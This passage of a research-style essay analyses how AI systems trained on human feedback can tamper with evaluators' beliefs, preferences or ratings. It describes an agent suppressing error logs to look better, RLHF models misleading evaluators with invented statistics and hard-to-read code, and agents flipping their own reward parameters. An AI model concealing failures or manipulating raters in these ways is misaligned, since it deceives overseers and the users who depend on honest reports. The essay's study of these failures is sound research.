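For one of these routes, a false belief about what the system did, Lang and colleagues provide a formal account. People who rate an assistant often see only part of its work. A ChatGPT user, for example, does not see the web pages that the system read but can still give its answer a thumbs-up. In the model, the system knows everything that happened, s, while the evaluator sees only an observation, o, such as a log file. On seeing o, the evaluator assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of events that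 might lie behind it. The work then has an apparent value of

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o)·G(s)

where the sum runs over all the possible sequences. The evaluator chooses by Boltzmann rationality as before, but according to apparent value. Developers who apply the usual formula will mistake apparent value for actual value, and will train the system to do work that looks good.

When apparent value exceeds actual value, the difference is the overestimation error. When it falls short, the difference is the underestimation error. Averaging over everything a system does gives

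apparent value = actual value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained system with the system that would actually serve the evaluator best. Deceptive inflation occurs when the trained system looks better than this reference and has a larger overestimation error. Overjustification occurs when it is worse than the reference and has a smaller underestimation error. The system hides something to look good in the first case, and sacrifices too much performance to prove that it did well in the second.

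They prove that if the best-looking behaviour and the best behaviour differ, at least one of these failures must occur, provided that events fully determine what the evaluator sees. This follows from the equation above, because the trained system has a higher apparent value than the reference but a lower actual value, so its overestimation must be larger or its underestimation smaller.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing only the drivers is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log records the error, the outcome is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5 because the evaluator dislikes concealment. A log that shows only the driver installation could then mean that the agent stopped there or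 that it hid a failure.

The table covers two situations. In one, the CUDA installation works half the time, and an evaluator who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In the other, it works only 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| Behaviour | Actual value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Actual value, 90% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
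|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

At 50% suspicion, the evaluator values the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. It therefore values a hidden failure at −2 when the true value is −5, and an honestly logged failure at its true value of −4. Hiding errors looks best to the evaluator, so training favours it even though logging them is the best behaviour, a problem called deceptive inflation. To prevent it in this example, the evaluator's suspicion would have to exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

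A more suspicious evaluator causes a different failure when the installation is unlikely to work. The agent should then stop after installing the drivers, but the evaluator takes the short log for a probable cover-up and values it at −4.4. Training therefore favours an attempt with full logging, which usually fails. This is overjustification. The evaluator has an accurate picture of what happened but gets a worse outcome. It is also belief tampering, but because the belief is true, an investigator who looks only for false statements would miss it.

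Inflation depends on the evaluator misjudging the agent's habits. An evaluator who knew that the agent always attempts the installation and hides its errors would read every short log as a failure and value it at −5. The evaluator would then value hiding errors at 3, which is its true value. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the system behaves would make no error on average, though they regard such an evaluator as unrealistic.

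The label "belief tampering" is justified here because the model rules out other explanations by having a single evaluator with fixed preferences, no moods, and a fixed way of turning expected value into choices. A real user who gives a high rating after reading a short log may have a false belief about CUDA, or may have stopped caring about it.

### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

If developers knew what an evaluator believed, they could try to take those beliefs into account when interpreting the rating. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they gave to the learning algorithm. Standard training failed to choose the best action in all four test settings. The algorithm given the evaluators' beliefs chose the best action in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

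It failed in the situation with 50% suspicion, where it still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the values of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely each seems to the evaluator. If the weights are equal, a value of 11 for both fits the feedback, but so does 0 for a success with logging and 22 for a success with errors suppressed. An algorithm that learns the second pair will hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and more of the same feedback can't remove it.

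Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, the general properties that a person cares about. They cite a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Developers who knew about that mistake could credit the approval to grasping, which the evaluators wanted, rather than to hovering.

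The supplement example shows how the correction works. Let the features be the chance of more energy and the cost, and suppose the developers know neither v nor c. They do know that a glowing message leaves the user believing p = 0.6 and a plain one p = 0.3, and feedback shows net values of 2 and −1. Then

0.6·v − c = 2 and 0.3·v − c = −1

which gives v = 10 and c = 4. With the p that the evidence supports, 0.3, the purchase is worth −1, and the developers have recovered the right answer from misled feedback.

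If every message left the user's belief at 0.6, only the first equation would be available. Both v = 10, c = 4 and v = 20, c = 10 would satisfy it, but the purchase would be worth −1 in the first case and −4 in the second. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of the combinations people believe they see. Feedback given under varied beliefs can therefore be more useful than many ratings given under the same belief.

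For this to work, developers would need to know which features the evaluator cares about, how far each is present in everything the system might do, and what the evaluator believes on seeing each observation. The method also assumes that preferences are fixed and reports are faithful. If the glowing message also came with a request for five stars, and this raised the first figure from 2 to 3.5, the same calculation would give v = 15 and c = 5.5. Developers would then mistake a reporting bias for a stronger desire for energy.

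Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a list of the features people use. They instead require only a model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows, and suggest building it from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper. They also mention a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", which can fit any feedback. This model cannot represent the difference between an evaluator who was fooled and one whose tastes changed, so a good fit to the ratings is not evidence that a model has separated the two.

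### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether ordinary training makes real people misjudge a model's work. The experiment used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

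They trained the models with rewards that stood in for human judgement. For the reading task, the rewards came from two reward models, trained to imitate people's evaluations. One learned from judgements of similar arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on simple tests.

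The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers to 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten. None of them knew whether an answer came from a model before or after training. In reading, approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one. In programming, it rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely improved.

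| Task and training reward | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The readers in the first row did worse than guessing, since a coin toss between two answers would be wrong half the time. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators weren't making less effort. Their comments help explain the errors. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests evaluators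 tended to write. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause.

The evaluators' errors look like false beliefs. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so they had little reason to approve an answer they thought was wrong. This makes narrow feedback tampering unlikely. Their preferences are also hardly relevant, because the right answer to a question about a passage doesn't depend on what they like.

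The evidence about how strongly they believed it is weaker. Programmers who claimed full confidence earned $9 if their judgement was correct and $1 if it was incorrect. Someone who thought a program was equally likely to be right or wrong would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence, and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Because the payments rewarded overstatement, some approvals may have been guesses, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities.

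Misleading these evaluators also differs from tampering with their beliefs. They judged the answers after training had finished, so their beliefs could not affect the models' reward. During training, the reward came from an imitation of human judgement or, in programming, from two automatic tests. The experiment shows that a system can learn to produce false beliefs in people without gaining reward through them. If developers had used the new ratings for further training, the evaluators' beliefs would have affected the reward, and the case would have been belief tampering as well as feedback tampering in the broad sense.

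Later work has cast doubt on how typical the training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a story without access to the story. The code also shortened the stories given to the model in training. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

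Chandna and colleagues then restored the full stories, switched to a newer language model, prompted it to reason step by step, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result may have depended on the older model or the prompting as well as on the missing text.

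In a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who have no time to check a long document. Some raters do work in a hurry, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation, so its error rates are a poor guide to what ordinary training produces.

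The critique does not overturn the finding that people believed the wrong answers they saw. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study and retrained models in only one of the three settings. They also accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. Their corrected model still got 28% of its answers wrong, and because they used no human evaluators, they could not tell whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

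## Choosing the variables of the causal diagram

Wen and colleagues could treat their evaluators' errors as false beliefs because each question had a known answer, so the evaluators' preferences hardly mattered. But a user's rating of a recommendation reflects their beliefs, preferences and politeness. Which of these get their own node in a causal influence diagram of the user partly determines whether tampering is labelled as belief, preference or feedback tampering.

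### Four diagrams of the same message

The assistant in the earlier example can send either a plain message or a glowing one. The glowing message raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 and approval from 27% to 88%, and changes nothing else. The diagrams below all represent this case and differ only in their nodes.

The simplest diagram has one node for the whole person:

message → user → thumbs-up

A directed path runs through the user, and the numbers show that the assistant has an incentive to influence the user. But the diagram doesn't specify how the assistant does this. It would look the same if the assistant had doubled v or pleaded for a good rating.

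An analyst can instead give separate nodes to the belief and to the fundamental value:

message → p → thumbs-up ← v

The analyst draws no arrow from the message to v, assuming that neither message changes how much the user values energy. Only p lies on a path from the message to the rating, so the analyst reports a possible incentive for belief tampering and rules out one for preference tampering. That conclusion depends on the assumption about these two messages. If the assistant could also dwell on the user's tiredness, the analyst would have to draw an arrow to v, and both p and v would meet the criterion.

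A company that sells supplements might care more about how much the user wants this one. Call that overall want W, where W = v·p − c. The diagram becomes

message → p → W → thumbs-up

The glowing message now changes two nodes on the path, raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 and W from −1 to 2. There is also an incentive on W, since approval would be 27% if W stayed at −1 while p rose. An analyst who reads W as "the user's preference" will therefore report both belief tampering and preference tampering. The message and the user are the same as before, and the second finding appears only because the diagram now has a node for a derived preference.

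The last diagram adds the reporting bias:

message → p → W → thumbs-up ← b

With the two original messages, b stays at zero and the results don't change. Adding b matters if the assistant can also send the plain message followed by a request for five stars, which raises b to 3. The analyst then draws an arrow from the message to b and can record that approval rose to 88% while W stayed at −1. Without b, the analyst has to explain the 88% with the other nodes. In the diagram with p and v, either p = 0.6 or v = 20 would fit, so narrow feedback tampering will look like belief or preference tampering.

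| Nodes between message and rating | What the glowing message changes | Where the effect of a request for five stars goes |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user | The user |
| p and v | p | Wrongly into p or v |
| p and W | p and W | Wrongly into W |
| p, W and b | p and W | b |

Even with b in the diagram, the analyst still has to choose which wants count as preferences. A user who gives the supplement five stars out of kindness wants to be kind. That kindness belongs in b if only wants about the supplement count. If everything the user wants counts, including what they want from the act of rating, the kindness is a preference and b becomes zero.

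### Where published models draw the lines

Researchers have made each of these choices for different purposes. Their usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model that consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and rewards. Everitt and Hutter, in their 2021 revision, state that tampering with a reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". One of their grid worlds shows why. An agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area and receives

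reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

The two Θ parameters are each either +1 or −1, and each flips when the agent steps on a particular tile. At the start, they are set so that the agent is rewarded for rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the parameters change to the values the designers want. A standard agent does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything.

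If we look only at the states and actions, this is a game with two switches, and the agent has found a good way to play it. The MDP doesn't specify that the two numbers represent the designers' reward function, or that the designers expected the agent to neither avoid the user nor touch the tiles. The agent's behavior becomes tampering once the designers add this information.

The same revision contains a similar point about cameras. If an agent tapes a picture of a diamond over a camera's lens, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the world and the image stays the same. But the relation between the image and the number of diamonds changes. An analyst sees the tampering only after choosing "number of diamonds" as a variable. Likewise, a glowing message about the supplement may affect a trusting user the way confident claims always do, and the damage shows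 up only in a diagram that also represents whether the supplement works.

Everitt and Hutter's diagrams have separate nodes for the intended reward function, which stays fixed, and the implemented one. In the supplement example, the intended function would value the purchase at −1 throughout. Raising p, doubling v and raising b would all appear as influence on how the implemented function learns from feedback. No arrow leads into the intended function, so the diagram cannot represent influence on what the user wants.

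Hofstätter's model adds that arrow. The implemented function then depends on both the new intended function and the agent's action, so the agent can influence it by changing the person or by bypassing them. The model therefore separates a changed mind from a corrupted record, but it doesn't separate p from v, because its "beliefs" node covers both. Hofstätter considers the objection that the extra node is redundant, because the implemented function already depended on the agent's actions and could account for any change in the person. Hofstätter replies that a separate node lets an analyst see when an agent might have a reason to lie to someone. The node adds no new behaviour to the model, but the smaller diagram cannot show when such a reason might exist.

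In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) deliberately use one variable, the cognitive state θ, for everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model, the dynamic reward MDP, adds θ to the ordinary state s. An action a can change both states, according to a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. In the supplement example, the purchase would score −1 under the first θ and 2 under the second, whichever of p, v and b the assistant had changed.

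Carroll and colleagues have a practical reason for not splitting θ. They define a person's reward function as whatever a state-of-the-art learning method would infer about how the person evaluates things now, and existing methods mix preferences with many other things. Such a method may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues think calling these results preferences would be misleading.

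They agree that it seems strange to say that a person who has only learned a fact has a new reward function, and they consider it important to model beliefs separately. But nobody can keep beliefs out of the learned reward function without a method for telling them apart from preferences. Whether a change counts as a change in the reward function therefore depends on how well current methods can separate the two, and better methods could reclassify some of these changes as changes in belief.

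Even if beliefs are separated, someone must decide which beliefs to use when scoring the system. If the score depends on the user's actual beliefs, the system can gain by deceiving them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one could instead score each event as the user would if their beliefs were correct. They also consider moving θ into the ordinary state, so that a single reward function covers every frame of mind. The most natural reading of this is that each moment is scored by the user's θ at that moment, which can reward the system for changing θ. Any other reading still requires choosing whose evaluation counts.

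*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) merges the routes in another way. It presents a simulator for studying tampering, built around a "corrupt feedback MDP". At each step, the agent can ask its feedback provider a question. The provider produces true feedback D, but the agent receives only c(s, k, D), where s is the new state, k is the question and c is a corruption function (not the cost in the supplement example). When the paper applies this to a personal assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to their idealised preferences before any manipulation. The corruption is the difference between those preferences and the ones the user reports, and it depends on the user's state of mind and on biases in their information.

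If these idealised preferences put the supplement at −1 and the user reports 2, the corruption is 3, whether it came from p, v or b. Kumar and colleagues treat a corrupted preference and corrupted feedback as the same event in their simulator, which stores the reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. If the agent moves the "offset" block, the next reward puts that block back in the right place. If it moves the "base" block, every later reading is wrong, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to where the base used to be. This separates temporary from permanent corruption, but it doesn't separate the three routes. For example, a passing mood and a brief misunderstanding would both resemble a moved offset block. The simulator doesn't need to separate beliefs from wants, because it is meant to show whether a given design tampers at all.

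| Model | False belief (p) | Stronger desire (v) | Reporting bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed intended function, changing implemented function | Implemented function | Implemented function | Implemented function |
| Both functions can change | Intended function | Intended function | Implemented function only |
| One cognitive state | Cognitive state | Cognitive state | Cognitive state |
| True feedback and corruption | Corruption | Corruption | Corruption |

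None of these models separates p from v. A paper that uses one of them can show that a design leaves an incentive to influence people, but not whether the influence would be belief tampering or preference tampering.

### One structure, two opposite judgements

Calling an influence "tampering" also requires a judgement that the designers did not intend it, which diagrams leave out. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two examples. In one, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, to exercise. Bob in his natural state and Diana while tired both score the system's action at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist and Diana has energy, they score these at 100 and −100.

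The two problems have the same states, actions, transitions and scores. Yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the influence and with Diana as she is after it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if each case has a right answer, it may not be possible to find it from the mathematics alone. They accept that, in principle, a complete model would include whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that anyone could elicit and represent every morally relevant fact in practice.

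Splitting θ to give belief its own node would distinguish Bob from Diana in some versions of the story, such as one where Bob changed because he came to believe false claims and Diana changed because her mood lifted. But a video could make Bob fond of conspiracy theories as entertainment without convincing him of anything, and then the extra node would not separate him from Diana. A diagram can show which route an influence took, but someone has to state a standard for judging whether the influence was unintended, and so whether it was tampering.

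### Variables that can change separately

The choice of nodes partly determines the route, and therefore the label, but the label need not be arbitrary, because some choices may be better than others. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that they are, while accepting that researchers who use different variables will often reach different conclusions about what causes what. One common test of a choice is whether each variable can change while the others stay as they are.

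This test follows from what "the effect of belief" means. To find the effect of p on the rating, we imagine changing p and letting anything else that affects the rating change only as a result. This is easy when the variables are p and v, because p can rise while v stays at 10.

To raise p to 0.6 while holding W at −1, v would have to fall from 10 to 5, since 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1. A change meant to affect only belief would therefore also halve the desire for energy. The problem is worse if the analyst puts v, p, c and W in the same diagram, because fixing the first three also fixes W, so W cannot be changed by itself even in imagination. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that the effect of one variable on another is undefined if the two are logically related, because the standard definitions assume that they are not. An analyst who wants W in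 the diagram should therefore mark the arrow from p to W as a definition and not count W as a further route.

A pair such as p and W contains the same information as p and v, given c, because v = (W + c)/p. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes examines what happens when researchers describe the same causal system with different but equivalent variables. He starts with two particles on a line, which can be described by their positions or by their midpoint and the distance between them. Pushing one particle changes one variable in the first description and both in the second. Spirtes notes that whether an action counts as manipulating a given variable depends on which other variables the system includes. Likewise, the glowing message changes only p when the other variable is v, but changes both variables when the other is W.

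One limit of the test is that an evaluative belief, such as the view that being tired at work is shameful, may not be separable from the desire that comes with it. It is also unclear how much an imagined intervention should count, since Dong requires only that an ideal intervention be conceivable, not that anyone could carry it out. Physicists can use Newton's laws to work out how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away, but psychologists have no comparable laws for predicting what would happen to v if p alone changed. The claim that p and v are separate therefore rests on whatever is known about how a person forms beliefs and desires.

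### When one change can happen in several ways

A variable can pass this test in one study and cause trouble in another. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, use the example of total cholesterol, which combines LDL cholesterol, a cause of heart disease, with HDL cholesterol, which protects against it. In their invented numbers, a person with medium total cholesterol has an 80% chance of heart disease if their HDL is low and their LDL is high, but a 10% chance if their HDL is high and their LDL is low. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on the chance of heart disease, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

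They describe several honest replies, such as giving the whole range from 10% to 80% or answering "can't tell". The misleading reply is to give one number as if it were the only possible result. A randomised trial would produce this kind of answer, because its average depends on how the diets in the trial happened to change cholesterol, and a reader could not tell this from the results.

The overall want W has the same structure. Raising W from −1 to 2 could mean raising p to 0.6 or doubling v to 20. The probability of buying the supplement depends only on W, so it is 88% in both cases. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a version of their example in which heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Setting the total to medium then gives a 30% chance of heart disease however this is done, although the effects on other illnesses still depend on the method.

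Other effects of W do vary with how it was raised. Suppose the user is also considering an exercise class, which they think has a 50% chance of giving them more energy and whose burden is 7. If the assistant raised p, the class is worth 10 × 0.5 − 7 = −2 to them, and they join with a probability of 12%. If it doubled v, the class is worth 20 × 0.5 − 7 = 3, and the probability is 95%. A trial that raised W through p in half its users and through v in the other half would find that about 54% joined, which is far from the rate in either half.

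Dong concludes more generally that an intervention is well defined only relative to a particular effect. A sales team can safely use W to predict purchases, but an investigator can't safely use it to find out what else the assistant has done to the user.

Ambiguous variables can also hide causes. In the cholesterol example, HDL affects a second illness, found in 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of people with high HDL. A search algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations reports that total cholesterol has no effect on this illness. Without that assumption, the result is "can't tell". The same could happen with W. If past assistants had only changed p, W would appear to have no effect on joining the exercise class, and an analyst would leave out the arrow. A new assistant that doubles v would then change how many users join, contrary to the diagram. The path criterion gives a firm answer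 only when a path is missing, and ambiguous variables can make that answer wrong.

Software may eventually help find ill-defined variables. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) proposes a way to detect them from statistical patterns in data. Such a method would be of little use on a log that contains only ratings, because the log has no measurements of p, v or W.

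### Testing one diagram against another

The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that many rival diagrams have different consequences. Suppose that after the glowing message, the user sees accurate evidence and p returns to 0.3. In the diagram with p and v, approval falls to 27%. In the diagram with p and W, the result depends on what W means. If W is defined as v·p − c, it falls to −1 and approval is again 27%. With that definition, the two diagrams give the same approval for every possible change to p and v, so an argument over whether the glowing message was also preference tampering is only about words.

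W might instead stand for a lasting desire that the glowing message creates and that then continues on its own. In that case, after the correction, W stays at 2 and the approval rate stays at 88%. This is a different claim about the user, and a correction could disprove it. The arrows alone don't distinguish the two meanings, so an analyst who means a lasting desire should draw W at two times, with an arrow from the earlier W to the later one.

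Adding an earlier cause to the diagram can also change the label for good reason. If v doubled because the assistant persuaded the user that more energy would win them a promotion, a diagram without that belief shows only preference tampering. A diagram that includes the belief implies that correcting it will bring v back to 10, and if that happens, the extra node is justified.

The strength of this reply depends on which changes an investigator can make. Swapping the glowing message for the plain one cannot separate the four diagrams, because they all give 88% approval for the glowing message and 27% for the plain one. Their predictions differ only when something changes between the message and the rating. With people, the investigator usually has to make that change by sending another message, and messages tend to change several things at once. Suppose the assistant doubled v, and the correction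 irritates the user enough to lower b to −3. Approval then depends on 20 × 0.3 − 4 − 3 = −1, which gives 27%, the same as if the assistant had changed only p. An investigator who assumes that the correction affected only belief will choose the wrong diagram.

A diagram isn't false just because a larger one includes more detail. Representing the user as a single node is consistent with every result above, but it doesn't let us predict what a correction will do. That single node may be enough for deciding whether to release a system, but choosing a repair requires more nodes.

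Some disagreements may also be impossible to settle by experiment. If v doubles, for example, Stigler and Becker might call the change a new skill, while Dietrich and List might call it a changed preference. If both sides expect the same behaviour after every intervention, the choice of label is a convention.

### A checklist for choosing and reporting variables

1. List the actions the system could have taken and say what rewarded it. A missing arrow may be correct for two particular messages and wrong for everything the system can write.
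2. Define each variable by what would change or measure it. "The user's preference" could mean the fundamental value v, the overall want W, or a desire that lasts after its cause has gone.
3. Check whether each variable can change while the others stay the same. If one is calculated from the others, mark it as a definition and do not count it as a separate route.
4. Include a node for reporting bias, or state that the analysis assumes faithful ratings. Say which preferences the bias is measured against.
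5. Give a reason for every missing arrow, especially one from the system's actions to what the person wants. Say whether the reason is evidence or an assumption.
6. For any variable that combines several things, ask whether the effect of interest depends on which of them changed. If it does, split the variable or report a range.
7. Name at least one change that would have different results under the most plausible rival diagram. If there is none, report the two labels as different names for the same finding.
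8. State who judged the influence unintended, and whether they relied on what the person wanted before it or after it.
9. If the variables cannot be separated, report an influence on the person's cognitive state by an unknown route.

For the glowing message, a report that follows this list might read: "Compared with the plain message, the glowing one raised approval from 27% to 88% by raising the user's estimate of how likely the supplement is to work. We assumed that it did not affect how much they value energy or how faithfully they rate. They want the supplement more because of the new estimate, so we do not count this as preference tampering. This account is wrong if approval stays at 88% after the user sees accurate evidence."

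## Testing people to tell the routes apart

An investigator who can work directly with a system's users or with study volunteers can deliberately make the kind of change that tells rival diagrams apart. In the supplement example, a few questions, a real purchase and one changed belief are enough to identify the route. But with real people it is hard to change one belief and nothing else, and most published studies measure only part of what the test requires.

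### A test for the supplement example

The investigator first asks what the user believes. A question such as "Out of 100 people like you, how many would get more energy from this supplement?" gives an estimate of p, and asking it before and after the conversation shows whether p changed.

To find out what trade-offs the user would make at a given belief, the investigator next asks the user to suppose that the supplement works for 10 people in 100, then 20, and so on, until buying and not buying seem equally good. At that point v·p = c, so the tipping point for p is c/v. It is 0.4 in the starting case and stays there if the assistant changed only p or b. If the assistant doubled v, the tipping point falls to 0.2. Halving c would have the same effect, so the investigator should also ask about another way to get more energy, such as an exercise class. The class becomes more attractive if v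 doubled, but not if the user only minds the supplement's cost less.

The investigator then compares ratings with choices that cost the user money. A thumbs-up is free, so a polite user can give one without wanting the supplement. Whether users buy the supplement with their own money depends on v·p − c, not on b.

Finally, the investigator convinces the user that the supplement works only 10% of the time and observes what happens to ratings and purchases. The table shows the results for the three changes that each raised approval to 88%. It also includes a fourth change, in which the assistant persuades the user to mind the cost less, so that c falls from 4 to 1. This is also a change of preference, because the user still knows the price.

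| What the assistant changed | Approval before | Purchases before | Approval at p = 0.1 | Purchases at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, from 0.3 to 0.6 | 88% | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| v, from 10 to 20 | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| c, from 4 to 1 | 88% | 88% | 50% | 50% |
| b, from 0 to 3 | 88% | 27% | 50% | 5% |

If the assistant only inflated p, the net value is now 10 × 0.1 − 4 = −3, and approval falls to 5%. If it doubled v, the net value is −2, and approval falls to 12%. A lower c and a higher b give the same approval, because 10 × 0.1 − 1 and 10 × 0.1 − 4 + 3 are both zero. But purchases differ, since half of the users who mind the cost less still buy, compared with 5% of those who were only rating more generously.

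Returning p to 0.3 would identify the case where p was inflated, but it would change nothing in the other three, where p was already 0.3. Lowering p to 0.1 changes the belief in all four cases, so it also shows how much approval changes with belief, and the size of that change depends on v.

The same measurements can also separate the routes when they are mixed. The log-odds of approval are v·p − c + b, and the log-odds of a purchase are v·p − c, so the difference between them is b. The user with p = 0.4, v = 12 and b = 1.2 approves 88% of the time and buys 69% of the time. These rates correspond to log-odds of 2 and 0.8, which gives b = 1.2. When p drops to 0.1, approval falls to 17%, or log-odds of −1.6. Dividing the fall of 3.6 by the change in belief, 0.3, gives v = 12, and the purchase rate then gives c = 12 × 0.4 − 0.8 = 4. This method assumes that people are equally consistent when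 they rate and when they buy.

An investigator can't observe a 5% chance in one user's decision, so they need many similar users. With 20 users, about one would still approve if the assistant had inflated p, and two or three would if it had doubled v. That difference is too small to tell the two apart. With 200 users, the expected numbers of approvals are about 9 and 24, respectively.

### What the numbers assume

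These predictions hold only if the user fully believes the correction and it doesn't change v or c. Suppose the assistant had inflated p, but the correction lowers the user's p only to 0.2 instead of 0.1. The net value is then −2 and approval is 12%, the same as if v had doubled. Asking for p again after the correction would reveal this if the user answers honestly.

Asking about p again doesn't help if the correction also changes something else. If v had doubled and the correction made the user resent the price, so that c rose to 5, approval would fall to 5% and the change in v would be mistaken for belief tampering. The opposite mistake happens when a want outlasts the belief that produced it, because approval stays high after the correction and belief tampering looks like preference tampering.

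The test also has an ethical problem, because an investigator who convinces real users that p is 0.1 when the evidence supports 0.3 is deceiving them. Investigators could avoid the deception by using a weaker product that really works 10% of the time, or by asking people to suppose that the chance is 10%. But people asked to suppose this may still rely on what they actually believe, and an imaginary purchase costs them nothing.

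### Effects that belong to no single route

Even a perfect test cannot always divide an effect between belief and preference. Suppose the assistant raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 and also doubles v from 10 to 20. The net value goes from −1 to 20 × 0.6 − 4 = 8, a rise of 9. Raising p alone would have added 3, and doubling v alone would have added another 3. The remaining 3 is an interaction,

(20 − 10) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 3

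which appears only because the user now sees a better chance of getting something they also value more. It belongs to neither the belief nor the preference.

An investigator can avoid reporting a separate interaction by choosing which change to count first. If the belief change comes first, it accounts for 3 and the preference change for 6. If the preference change comes first, the figures swap. Splitting the interaction evenly gives 4.5 each, but the even split is an accounting convention, so it isn't evidence about the user.

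So the question "How much of this was belief tampering?" is too ambiguous to answer as worded. The belief would have added 3 by itself, but correcting it now would remove 6, because v is still 20. Someone deciding whether to send out a correction needs the second number.

The interaction also depends on the scale, being positive in net value but negative in approval. Either change alone would have raised approval from 27% to 88%, a rise of 61 points. Both together raise net value to 8 and approval to above 99.9%. That is a rise of 73 points in approval, less than the 122 points the separate rises add up to. A report of an interaction should therefore always say which scale it uses. The scale also affects how large a correction appears, since the same correction that removes two thirds of the rise in net value lowers approval only to 88%.

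### Interventions that change several things at once

Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions on people are likely to be both "fat-handed" and "soft". A fat-handed intervention changes several variables at once. A soft one shifts a variable without fixing its value, so the variable's other causes still affect it. Telling a user that the supplement works 10% of the time is soft, because the user will weigh that figure against a friend's recommendation. It is also fat-handed if it makes the user worry about side effects or distrust the assistant. Eronen believes there are currently no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both fat-handed and soft.

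That seems too pessimistic about softness. If the investigator asks for p after the correction, the calculation can use whatever figure the person reports. Fat-handedness is the more serious fault, because the investigator would have to measure everything else that the correction might have changed. It also differs from the ambiguity of manipulating total cholesterol, where one variable can change in several ways. Here the correction changes several separate variables together, and it would still do so if the diagram showed each one separately.

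Information about a single fact can still be fat-handed. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018), Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey show that people who learn one thing about a situation often revise their beliefs about other things. For example, describing an imaginary country as a democracy changes where people think it is. Likewise, a user who learns that a supplement rarely works may infer that the manufacturer is careless and the pills may be unsafe, which adds to c.

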